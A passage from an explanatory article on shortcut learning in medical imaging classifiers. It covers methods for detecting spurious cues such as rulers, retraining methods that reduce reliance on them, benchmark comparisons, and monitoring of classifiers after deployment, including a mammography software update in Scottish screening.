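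Looking for outliers can also miss a cue that the classifier uses for most of a class, because the cue will not stand out as unusual. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to images of diseased intestines, and it did not always appear as a clear outlier. An unusual cluster can also be legitimate, for example if it contains a rare type of melanoma, so a specialist has to inspect it. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with datasets where very few images contradicted the cue, which is where a shortcut is most likely.

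### Searching for a concept

Reveal2Revise is a framework for finding and correcting shortcuts, and Pahde and colleagues extended its detection steps. Clustering supplies the first few suspicious images. The software then learns what they have in common and finds more of them:

1. Collect some photos with a ruler and some without.
2. Run them through the network and record the activity of each unit in one layer.
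3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its weights form a list *h*, called a concept activation vector, which points from "no ruler" towards "ruler".
4. Score every other photo by multiplying its activities *a* by these weights: bias score = *h*₁*a*₁ + *h*₂*a*₂ + …
5. Have a person check the highest-scoring photos and correct their labels, then repeat from step 2.
6. Trace the score back to the pixels, using relevance propagation, to see where the ruler is.

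With two units and *h* = (0.8, 0.6), a photo with activities of 5 and 2 scores 5.2, while one with activities of 1 and 1 scores 1.4. The person therefore checks the first photo before the second.

This procedure found rulers in photos labelled as having none, and pacemakers in unlabelled chest X-rays. Whole vectors generally worked better than single units. Pacemakers were detectable in layers near the output but not in earlier ones.

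A high bias score shows that the network encodes the ruler but, as with sex and race, does not prove that the network uses it. The concept method in Adebayo and colleagues' study goes further by moving the activations slightly along the vector and recording how often this raises the score for "malignant". This is closer to a counterfactual test, but it changes the activations rather than the photo, and the changed activations may not match any real image.

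### Comparing three networks with OSCAR

Clustering and concept vectors still depend on a person recognising the cue, but nobody can point to everything in an X-ray that indicates a patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposed OSCAR, which replaces visual judgement with a statistical test.

To test, for example, whether a classifier for pleural effusion uses the patient's sex, OSCAR compares it with two other networks, one trained to detect effusion on data in which sex and effusion are unrelated and one trained to predict sex. OSCAR makes heatmaps for all three networks on the same test images, divides each map into regions and ranks the regions by importance. Each network's profile consists of the median rank of each region across all the images.

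If the suspect network *T* and the sex network *S* rank regions similarly, the reason could be that both tasks involve the same part of the chest. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced network *B* can explain, using a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (*r*ₜₛ − *r*ₜᵦ × *r*ₛᵦ) / √[(1 − *r*ₜᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₛᵦ²)]

Here *r*ₜₛ is the correlation between the profiles of *T* and *S*, and the other two are their correlations with *B*. If *r*ₜₛ is 0.8 and the other two are both 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.73, which is suspicious. If *r*ₜₛ is still 0.8 but the other two are 0.9 and 0.85, the partial correlation falls to 0.15, because the balanced network explains nearly all of the similarity.

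In one experiment, effusion matched sex in all but 50 of 10,000 training X-rays, and OSCAR's partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. A linear probe predicted sex from the first type of network with an AUC of 0.92 when there were 50 exceptions and 0.91 when the data were balanced. OSCAR was therefore much more sensitive than the probe to the change in the network's reliance on sex.

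This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. OSCAR can test for a cue that people cannot see, but only if somebody suspects the attribute and has labels for it. The images must also be aligned so that a region shows the same part of the body in each, which is realistic for chest X-rays but not for skin photos. Any faults in the heatmaps also affect the results. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a smooth heatmap tend to have similar ranks, so the test may overstate how certain a correlation is.

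### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| External testing | The classifier does worse on images from another source | Shortcuts that also work there |
| Subgroup testing | Errors vary with a labelled cue | Groups that nobody labelled |
| Counterfactual edit | The output depends on the cue, in the images tested | Cues that nobody edited |
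| Heatmap | The method assigns relevance to part of an image | Cues spread over the whole image |
| SpRAy | The classifier treats some images in an unusual way | Cues it uses for most of a class |
| Concept search (Reveal2Revise) | The network encodes the cue, and these images probably contain it | Cues with no initial examples |
| OSCAR | The classifier and an attribute network favour the same regions, beyond what a balanced network explains | Attributes that nobody recorded |

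Only the counterfactual edit directly shows that a model relies on a particular cue. It is also among the narrowest tests, so the other tests are most useful for deciding what to edit.

### Estimating external performance without external data

A developer with images from only one hospital cannot run an external test. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose estimating its result by destroying the medical content of the images. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each image, so that an X-ray turns into grey noise, and train a network on the result. The only information left is how many pixels there are of each brightness. If the network can still predict the disease, the researchers attribute its success to differences in acquisition. They then subtract that success from the ordinary internal score:

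estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

The 0.5 is the score expected by chance, so if the network learns nothing from the shuffled images, the estimate equals the internal score. The table gives the results for X-rays and CT scans. Some estimates differ by 0.01 from the formula's result because of rounding.

| Training images | External images | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
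|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
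| Diagnostic lung CT | Radiotherapy lung CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The estimates are most useful in the last two rows, where the internal score was about 0.3 too high. For networks trained on CheXpert, the uncorrected internal score was closer to the truth than the estimate was. Across all the data, which also included heart traces, lung sounds and medical notes, the internal score was too high by 0.20 on average and the estimate was too low by 0.04. The estimate had one large error, for heart traces, where it was 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70.

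The subtraction assumes that the ordinary network relies on brightness as much as the shuffled one does, but it may not if the disease is easy to see. Brightness can also be a real sign of disease, since fluid in the chest makes an X-ray whiter. Both problems can make the estimate too low. Shuffling also erases positional cues, such as the height of the shoulders in the COVID-19 images, so the estimate can be too high when a classifier uses them.

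The formula also gives the same estimate for every hospital, although a classifier can do well at one and badly at another. The AUC can differ even for a single pair of datasets. Rafferty and Rajan measured 0.501 when they moved a network from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, compared with 0.73 here. A low estimate is a good reason to investigate the dataset, but an external test is still needed when the estimate is high.

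### A worked audit of a skin dataset

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset from two clinics, one for cancer and one for general dermatology. The clinics use different cameras, and rulers appear mostly in the cancer clinic's images. Suppose a developer has such a dataset, with 2,000 malignant and 2,000 benign moles. The numbers in this example are invented.

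The records include the clinic, the patient's age and sex, and the date. The developer and a dermatologist look through 200 random photos and list everything that is not skin. They find rulers and ink, and an assistant labels both in all 4,000 photos. Rulers appear in 1,400 of the malignant photos and 400 of the benign ones. Among the 1,800 photos with a ruler, 78% are malignant, which leaves 0.76 bits of uncertainty. Among the 2,200 without one, 27% are malignant, which leaves 0.85 bits. The weighted average is 0.81 bits. Half of all the photos are malignant, so the uncertainty before checking for a ruler is 1 bit, and the utility of the ruler is 0.19.

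| Attribute | Utility | Detectability within each label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.19 | 0.90 | Test first |
| Age | 0.06 | 0.10 | Ask the dermatologist |
| Clinic | 0.03 | 0.85 | Test |
| Ink | 0.02 | 0.80 | Test |
| Sex | 0.00 | 0.15 | Low priority |

The developer trains a classifier and tests it on 800 held-out photos. It is right about 88% of them, but the results look worse when the developer separates the groups.

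| Group | Photos | Flagged as malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 280 | 266 (95%) |
| Malignant, no ruler | 120 | 84 (70%) |
| Benign, with ruler | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Benign, no ruler | 320 | 16 (5%) |

Next, the developer clusters the photos by the relevance of the network's internal features. One small cluster contains 12 photos of benign moles with a round blue sticker, which nobody had noticed in the 200 photos. The developer builds a concept vector from those 12 and uses it to find 45 more photos with stickers. A nurse at the general clinic had used the stickers to mark moles that needed no treatment. The developer adds stickers to the list of cues to test.

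For the counterfactual test, the developer pastes a ruler into the 320 benign photos that have none. The number flagged rises from 16 to 80. A blank strip of the same size raises it only to 18, so the ruler itself causes nearly all the increase. Painting over the rulers in the 280 malignant photos lowers the number flagged from 266 to 238, while painting over an equal area of bare skin lowers it only to 265.

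The classifier relies on rulers, but they explain only part of the gap in sensitivity between melanomas photographed with and without them. Removing the rulers from images lowered sensitivity from 95% to 85%, but the classifier flagged only 70% of melanomas photographed without one. The other 15 percentage points must have another cause. Perhaps doctors didn't measure the smallest melanomas, which are also the hardest to recognise. Someone using only the subgroup test would have attributed the whole 25-point gap to rulers.

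Suppose the developer retrains the classifier, and adding a ruler no longer changes any of the 320 decisions. The true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/320). The ruler may also still shift scores without moving them across the threshold, which would matter at a clinic that uses a different threshold. Another manufacturer's ruler might still cause false alarms, since only four of the six scale bars that Winkler and colleagues tested had a large effect. The retrained classifier could also now rely on the ink or the stickers instead, so the developer has to repeat those tests.

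Even if a test finds that rulers don't affect the classifier's scores, the cameras still might. A camera affects the whole photo, so the developer can't edit a photo to look as if the other camera took it and be confident that nothing else has changed. The best test would be to photograph the same moles with both cameras and compare the scores.

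## Training methods that reduce reliance on spurious cues

Once a developer knows that a skin classifier relies on rulers, the next step is to retrain it so that it no longer does. Retraining methods differ mainly in how many training images need a label for whether a ruler is present. Some methods need this label on every image, some on only part of the data, and some on none.

### Cue labels for every image

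*Reweighting* changes how much each image counts in the average error. If a dataset of *n* images has *G* groups, each image in a group of size *n*₉ gets the weight

*w* = *n* / (*G* × *n*₉)

and training minimises the weighted average

weighted error = (−*w*₁ ln *p*₁ − *w*₂ ln *p*₂ − … − *w*ₙ ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Every group then has the same influence, however small it is.

In the invented clinic with 1,000 photos, a photo of a malignant mole gets a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 450) = 0.56 if it includes a ruler and 1,000 / (4 × 50) = 5 if it doesn't. Training could arrive at a ruler rule or a mole rule. The ruler rule gives "malignant" a probability of 90% if there is a ruler and 10% if there isn't. The mole rule ignores the ruler, correctly classifies 80% of the moles in every group, and gives each of its answers a probability of 80%.

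| Group | Photos | Weight | Error of ruler rule | Error of mole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 450 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 50 | 5 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Benign, with ruler | 50 | 5 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Benign, no ruler | 450 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary average | | | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average | | | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Largest group error | | | 2.30 | 0.50 |

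The ruler rule has a lower average loss than the mole rule before reweighting, but a higher one after. A real network would combine the two kinds of evidence, and reweighting would also make it rely less on the ruler. The ruler's log-odds weight falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while the mole's stays at 1.39.

*Balanced sampling* has the same aim but changes which images the network trains on. The developer can keep 50 photos from each group and discard the other 800, or draw the rare photos nine times as often as the common ones. Repeating photos adds no new information, and a large network may memorise the 50 malignant moles without a ruler. The network's error on them is then close to zero, so multiplying it by five has little effect.

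Both methods also train the network as if half of all moles were malignant. In a clinic where only 5% are, staff would have to adjust the network's outputs for the lower rate, and a predicted 80% probability of malignancy would become about 17%.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average with the largest group error:

minimise max(error in group 1, error in group 2, …, error in group *G*)

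The mole rule also has the best result in the table by this measure. Delzer and Bender explain that the usual algorithm still trains on all groups at every step, but gives more weight to those whose errors have been large. The weights depend on the network's errors on each group, whereas in reweighting they depend only on the group's size. This helps when a group is hard for a reason other than rarity. It could do harm if the group is hard because many of its labels are wrong.

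Group DRO is also vulnerable to memorisation, so its users strongly penalise large parameters and stop training early. They can also add *C* / √*n* to each group's error, where *n* is the number of images in the group and *C* is a constant they choose. If *C* is 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of eight images and 0.05 for a group of 392, which shifts more weight to the smaller group.

### Removing the cue from the features

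With the same labels, a developer can try to remove the cue from the network's features. *Adversarial removal* uses the same arrangement as the shortcut test for age, with a second output layer that predicts the ruler. Training adjusts the shared features to minimise

label error − λ × cue error

The minus sign means that the features improve when the second layer does worse.

Another approach splits the features into two parts, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the cue, and penalises any dependence between them:

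total error = (label error + cue error) / 2 + λ × dependence of *z*₁ and *z*₂

One measure of dependence is *mutual information*, the reduction in uncertainty that G-AUDIT uses as an attribute's utility. It is hard to calculate for a network's features, so developers train a further network, *T*, to distinguish real pairs, in which *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the same image, from shuffled pairs, in which they come from different images:

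estimate = average of *T* over real pairs − ln(average of e^*T* over shuffled pairs)

Suppose each part is "yes" or "no" equally often, and the two parts agree in 90% of images. Shuffled pairs agree 50% of the time. The best *T* is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 for a pair that agrees and ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61 for one that doesn't. The second term is then zero, so the estimate is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. If the parts agreed in only half of the images, *T* could not distinguish matched pairs from shuffled ones, and the estimate would be zero.

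*Distance correlation* is a simpler measure that needs no extra network. It checks whether images far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂.

All these penalties can conflict with accuracy unless the data are balanced first. When disease and cue agree in 95% of the training images, even a perfect disease classifier's predictions match the cue 95% of the time, so the penalty counts against correct answers.

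### Cue labels for some images

*Last-layer retraining* keeps the network's features and trains only a new output layer, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. The method assumes that the network has already learned features of the disease but its output layer gives them too little weight. This can be false, since some networks in the simplicity-bias experiments did not use the more complex feature at all. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If only eight images show a malignant mole without a ruler, a balanced set of four groups can contain at most 32 images.

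Other methods use the concept activation vector *h* that points from "no ruler" towards "ruler". The projection method P-ClArC moves every image to the same position along *h*:

corrected features = *a* − (score of *a* − average score without rulers) × *h*

With *h* = (0.8, 0.6), a photo with activities of 5 and 2 has a ruler score of 5.2. If photos without rulers average 1.4, the correction subtracts 3.8 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves activities of 1.96 and −0.28, for a score of 1.4. The correction also removes real evidence if the features for malignancy partly point in the same direction as *h*.

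A related method, RR-ClArC, leaves the features in place and adds a penalty to the training error:

λ × (change in output per unit of movement along *h*)²

The penalty is zero if moving a photo's features towards "ruler" leaves the output unchanged.

### No cue labels

*Just Train Twice* first trains a weaker network, then trains a second one that gives extra weight to the images the first got wrong. If the first network relied on rulers, many of its errors will be moles for which the presence or absence of a ruler was misleading. But the errors will also include difficult or wrongly labelled moles. If the first network has memorised its training images, it will make too few errors on them for the method to use.

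*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) uses an expert's judgement instead of cue labels. Software makes the smallest plausible edit to an image that changes the classifier's decision, and the expert says whether the correct answer has changed too. If adding a ruler changes the decision from "benign" to "malignant", the expert still calls the mole benign, and the edited photo is added to the training set with that label. CFKD can therefore create examples of a group that is missing from the data, which reweighting cannot do because there are no images to weight.

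### WILDS

In an early comparison on real images, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested group DRO and two methods designed for data from several sources, CORAL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). CORAL penalises differences between sources in the averages and covariances of the features. IRM penalises features for which the best output layer differs from source to source.

The researchers trained networks on Camelyon17 patches from three hospitals, used patches from a fourth to choose the best version, and tested it on patches from a fifth, whose slides looked the most distinctive. For FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 62 types of building and land use, they trained on images from 2002–2013 and tested on images from 2016–2018. The table gives accuracy.

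| Method | Slides, training hospitals | Slides, fourth hospital | Slides, fifth hospital | Satellite, all regions | Satellite, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 31.7% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% | 50.8% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 30.8% |

None of the robust methods beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital or in Africa, the region with the lowest accuracy. When the researchers tuned CORAL and IRM, they chose the weakest penalties they had tried for both datasets.

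These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. Every hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so there was no correlation between hospital and label for the methods to remove. In the satellite experiment, the methods grouped training images by year, but the final score depended on regions, so group DRO did not treat Africa as a separate group during training. On a third dataset, of online comments, the training groups included those that determined the score, and group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

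Ordinary training on the slides still gives much the same result. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated this training with the same type of network and reports 96.6% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the two other hospitals.

Koh and colleagues trained their slide networks from scratch, but many developers now adapt a pretrained model. Fine-tuning pathology models on matched stains has made their features much less dependent on the laboratory. For FMoW, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares ways of adapting CLIP. Its own method and a simple squared penalty tied for the best worst-region accuracy, while CLIP without fine-tuning did poorly.

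### A benchmark with a 95% cue

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested these methods on strong, known cues. In one task, networks had to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays, and the patient's sex matched the label in 95% of the training images. In another, they had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the cue was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies. In the "reversed" test sets, the cue contradicted the label in 95% of images.

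| Method | X-rays, reversed: AUC | Eye scans, reversed: AUC | Training time, X-rays / eye scans (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 / 5 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 / 6 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 / 11 |
| Adversarial removal, balanced | 0.72 | 0.92 | 8 / 12 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 / 11 |
| Distance correlation, balanced | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 / 10 |
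| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 / 76 |
| Mutual information, balanced | 0.84 | 0.97 | 23 / 63 |

On X-rays, balanced sampling achieved nearly all of the possible improvement and was the fastest method. Adding feature separation to balanced sampling helped more on the eye scans, although the result for balanced sampling alone varied considerably between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.09). The distance correlation penalty did little for X-rays until the researchers balanced the data, as one would expect if the penalty conflicts with accuracy. The mutual-information method did well without balancing, so such a conflict doesn't always prevent a method from working.

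Balanced sampling reduced the use of the cue without removing it from the features. After balancing alone, a nearest-neighbour classifier could still identify the filter from the disease features of the eye scans 80% of the time, compared with 55% after balancing and distance correlation together and 50% by chance. A developer who judged the methods by how well they hid the cue would have underrated balancing.

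The benefit also depended on the strength of the cue. For eye scans, clear gains appeared only when the cue matched the label in about 90% of training images, while for X-rays some methods already helped at 70–85%. The benchmark reports AUC rather than worst-group accuracy, so it does not show how many errors remain in the rarest group at a given threshold.

### Several cues at once

Real datasets usually contain more than one cue. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual-information method to several. Their network has one part for the disease and one for each cue, and its training error is

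γ₀ × label error + γ₁ × error on cue 1 + γ₂ × error on cue 2 + … + λ × mutual information between the disease part and all the cue parts

The multipliers γ change during training so that easy cues do not crowd out the main task.

In one experiment, networks had to tell younger from older adults on brain MRI, and in another they had to detect pleural effusion on X-rays. Each task had two cues that matched the label in 90% of training images: sex and source study for MRI, and sex and age for X-rays. The table gives accuracy on images where the cues follow the training pattern, reverse it, or are unrelated to the label.

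| Method | MRI: same / reversed / no link | X-rays: same / reversed / no link |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96.3% / 27.2% / 70.2% | 82.6% / 42.6% / 64.0% |
| Correction for one cue | 74.4% / 45.7% / 58.9% | 87.2% / 51.0% / 71.4% |
| Balanced sampling | 91.8% / 81.9% / 87.3% | 77.7% / 70.3% / 76.4% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% / 82.8% / 82.6% | 86.3% / 70.4% / 76.5% |

MIMM-X was the most accurate method on the reversed images, but balanced sampling came within a percentage point of it. On MRI scans with no link, balanced sampling was almost five points more accurate than MIMM-X. In a third experiment, which induced a link with sex and left the links with age and other lung diseases unchanged, accuracy on the reversed images was 70.2% for MIMM-X and 69.4% for balanced sampling.

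Balancing and estimating mutual information both take a lot of computation. Fay and colleagues criticize balancing for this because repeating images made their MRI training set 224% larger, but in the benchmark by Müller and Berens, estimating mutual information took far longer than balancing. MIMM-X may be more useful when the groups are too small to balance. Groups shrink quickly as cues are added, since three yes-or-no cues and two labels already make 16 groups.

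### Corrections with very few exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with the cue matching the label in 98% of them and only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They used their two-hospital Camelyon17 dataset and a second version in which healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals and only the cancer images came mostly from one. They also used celebrity photos, where sex was the cue for blond hair, and 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size was a natural cue for maturity. The table gives worst-group accuracy with correct cue labels for the methods that need them.

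| Correction | Hospitals, both classes skewed | Hospitals, cancers skewed | Blond hair | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 42.1% | 38.2% | 48.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 23.0% | 60.5% | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 53.9% | 75.6% | 39.4% | 66.7% |
| P-ClArC | 62.6% | 65.3% | 38.8% | 66.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | 45.9% | 36.2% | 52.1% | 66.7% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the last three methods, which are based on explanations, generally did better. CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings. The medical results are less clear. When only the cancers were skewed, group DRO did best and CFKD made results slightly worse for the worst-performing group.

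The comparison also favours CFKD because Bender helped to devise it and because the "expert" was a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. A human expert would be a fairer test and could be slower and less consistent. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had already learned. In most cases the network classified all 32 correctly before retraining began, which left almost no error to reduce. The method worked well on follicles, where it had 372 images and accuracy started at 81.6%.

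Methods that use cue labels also depend on the quality of those labels. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct labels with ones derived from clustered heatmaps, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the second hospital dataset fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, lower than the uncorrected network's. The derived labels were wrong for about a third of the healthy tissue.

Last-layer retraining took only a few passes through its small dataset, and P-ClArC took one or two minutes. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data but never took more than two hours. RR-ClArC sometimes needed over 200 passes, each taking up to twice as long as normal, as well as an extensive search for good settings. CFKD was the most demanding because it required a trained image generator and four edited versions of every image.

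### Is more varied data enough?

These methods are arguably unnecessary if the training data comes from enough different places, because that variety should break the correlations that shortcuts depend on.

There is some evidence that training on more varied images improves accuracy. When Koh and colleagues moved one of a fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Including later satellite images, without enlarging the training set, raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. In both cases, however, the new images came from the same hospital or period as the test images.

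Adding data from new sources may not weaken the link between a cue and the label. If a second skin clinic uses rulers in the same way as the first, adding its 1,000 photos doubles every group and leaves the ruler's log-odds weight at 2.20. If the new source has a different rate of disease, adding it can create a link that neither source had alone, as happened with pneumonia at NIH and Mount Sinai. Variety helps when the cue varies among cases with the same label, which a developer can check by counting the cases in each group.

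### When invariance removes real information

CORAL and adversarial removal are both designed to produce features that contain no information about the source or the cue. This would be the right goal if the cue contained no real information about the label.

Region is informative about land use in FMoW, because the African images show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes than images from other regions. Suppose single homes make up 30% of the images in one region and 10% in another with the same number of images. A classifier whose outputs are unrelated to region must label the same share of images as single homes in both, so it will mislabel at least 10% of the images across the two regions, even if every home is easy to recognise.

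A less demanding goal is for the output not to depend on the cue among cases with the same correct label. A perfect classifier meets this goal even if homes are three times as common in one region as in another.

Ignoring a cue also lowers accuracy on data where the cue still predicts the label. In the MRI experiment, MIMM-X lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 84.2% on images that followed the training pattern and raised it from 27.2% to 82.8% on those that reversed it. If more than about 82% of the images in use followed the training pattern, the uncorrected network would be more accurate overall. But its errors would be concentrated among the exceptions, such as patients whose sex is unusual for their diagnosis, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for.

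### Taking a correction to a new site

A classifier that no longer relies on one spurious cue can still fail elsewhere if it has another cue to use. In the X-ray experiment with two cues, correcting for either sex or age alone raised accuracy on reversed images only from 42.6% to 51.0%, while correcting for both raised it to 70.4%. The second cue may also be unplanned. In the two-hospital slides, Delzer and Bender found that a black bar across some images happened to appear only with healthy tissue.

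The best settings for P-ClArC may not transfer between datasets. On one version of the blond-hair data, it worked best with the correction inserted after the fourth layer of the network, and on the other version, after the sixth. Inserting it after the first layer helped slightly in one version and was the worst choice in the other. A developer with two validation images in each rare group has little chance of finding the right setting.

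Success at one new hospital is limited evidence of success at another. In WILDS, CORAL and IRM were both slightly more accurate than ordinary training at the fourth hospital, but 11 and 6 points less accurate at the fifth. The accuracy of ordinary training at the fifth hospital also varied widely between random starts (a standard deviation of 6.4 points). Some of those networks did well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them from the training and validation images. Corrections that closed gaps between patient groups in Boston were similarly unreliable at other hospitals.

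## Checking and monitoring classifiers in deployment

A classifier that does well at a new hospital can still fail there later if the hospital buys a different scanner, updates the software on an old one, or starts to receive sicker patients because a nearby clinic has closed. A satellite image classifier can fail when an operator replaces an ageing satellite with one that measures slightly different bands. The classifier may also change, since manufacturers regularly update products that regulators have cleared, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes about mammography.

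### A software update in Scottish breast screening

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and the service recalls women with suspicious results for further tests. A regional Scottish programme tested a commercial classifier on past mammograms from 55,916 women. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) had already assessed the classifier on 275,900 mammograms from several manufacturers' machines.

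With the manufacturer's threshold, the classifier would have recalled 47.7% of the Scottish women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The classifier's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the threshold was the main problem. Its developers had calibrated the classifier on an older mammography machine made by the same company as Scotland's, but had never evaluated it on the model used there.

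A new threshold fitted to local data reduced recalls, but the monthly figures then jumped at each of four machines, on different dates. Each date matched an update to that machine's own software.

| Software on the mammography machine | Classifier's monthly recall rate | First human reader's monthly recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.7 | 8.3–13.2% | 3.8–6.9% |
| Version 1.8 | 23.8–38.6% | 2.5–7.9% |

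The classifier had not changed during this time. A change in the patients is unlikely to explain the jump, because the jump followed each machine's update and the human reader's recall rate stayed about the same. With a separate threshold for each software version, the classifier recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first human reader flagged 261 of those cancers and recalled only 5.4% of women.

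The classifier's scores rose when only the image processing had changed, so they depended on how the images were produced. This does not prove that the classifier had learned a shortcut, because images that looked unfamiliar might score higher even if software version and cancer were unrelated in its training data.

Developers may have few images they can use to prepare for a software update. In a collection of 40,204 mammography studies described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, software version 1.7 for this model of machine accounts for 1.8% of studies and version 1.8 for 2.5%. The paper also warns that software versions may correlate with time, so a change in cancer rates over the years could make version correlate with label.

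### Local validation before use

An operator's first check is to run the classifier on the hospital's own past images, and then on live images without showing staff the results. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did both with a Google classifier. On past mammograms from 115,973 women, it recalled 10.9% of those imaged on the newer machine that had caused trouble in Scotland and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

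The researchers then ran the classifier silently at 12 London screening sites, with thresholds based on images from about 2016. In about the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Without the silent period, these extra recalls would have reached patients or the panels that settle disagreements between readers.

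Local validation can require more data than many hospitals could assemble. To set a threshold for the Scottish site, the manufacturer received 16,204 screens, including 200 with confirmed cancer, and later needed another 35 cancer cases from after the software update.

Local validation tests a classifier on the hospital's own patients and machines, unlike an external test in a research paper. But a classifier that relies on rulers in the image will still pass if the hospital's doctors place them beside suspicious moles, and any result applies only until the scanner or the doctors' practice changes.

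### Automated image quality control

Software can check each image before it reaches the classifier. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a tool developed and tested on X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. It evens out differences in pixel brightness between manufacturers, corrects rotated images, removes text and borders, and flags poor-quality images for review. It was designed to clean research datasets, not for live monitoring, but a hospital could apply similar checks to incoming images.

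AutoQC removed all text and markers from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. In about one image in 200, it misclassified jewellery or metal on clothing as a marker and painted over part of the lung.

The quality score was less reliable. It caught only 34.0% of poor images, though it passed 96.7% of good ones. Most of the misses were images with scratches or missing pixels. With those excluded, the score caught all the remaining poor images, which were blurred, over-sharpened, low in contrast or badly framed.

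Cleaning images only in deployment can make a classifier less accurate. Selby and colleagues trained networks to recognise frontal X-rays. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, presumably because it had relied on the markers. Networks trained on images without text performed well whether or not the test images contained text. An operator should therefore use the same cleaning steps as the developer.

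Image quality checks cannot catch a shortcut that relies on a normal feature of a good image. A sharp, well-framed X-ray will pass even if it shows a chest drain or has the usual grain of the intensive care unit's portable machine.

### Detecting shifted inputs

Other software compares a batch of recent images with a reference set from the time of validation. This needs no diagnoses, so it can run every week. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of test on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

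The simpler test compares the classifier's outputs on the two batches. For every possible threshold, it calculates the share of outputs below that threshold in each batch, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of the reference outputs are below 0.5 but only 75% of the new ones are, the difference at that threshold is 0.15. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, a maximum difference of about 0.07 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

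The other test compares features of the images, which come from a separate network. It calculates

shift² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

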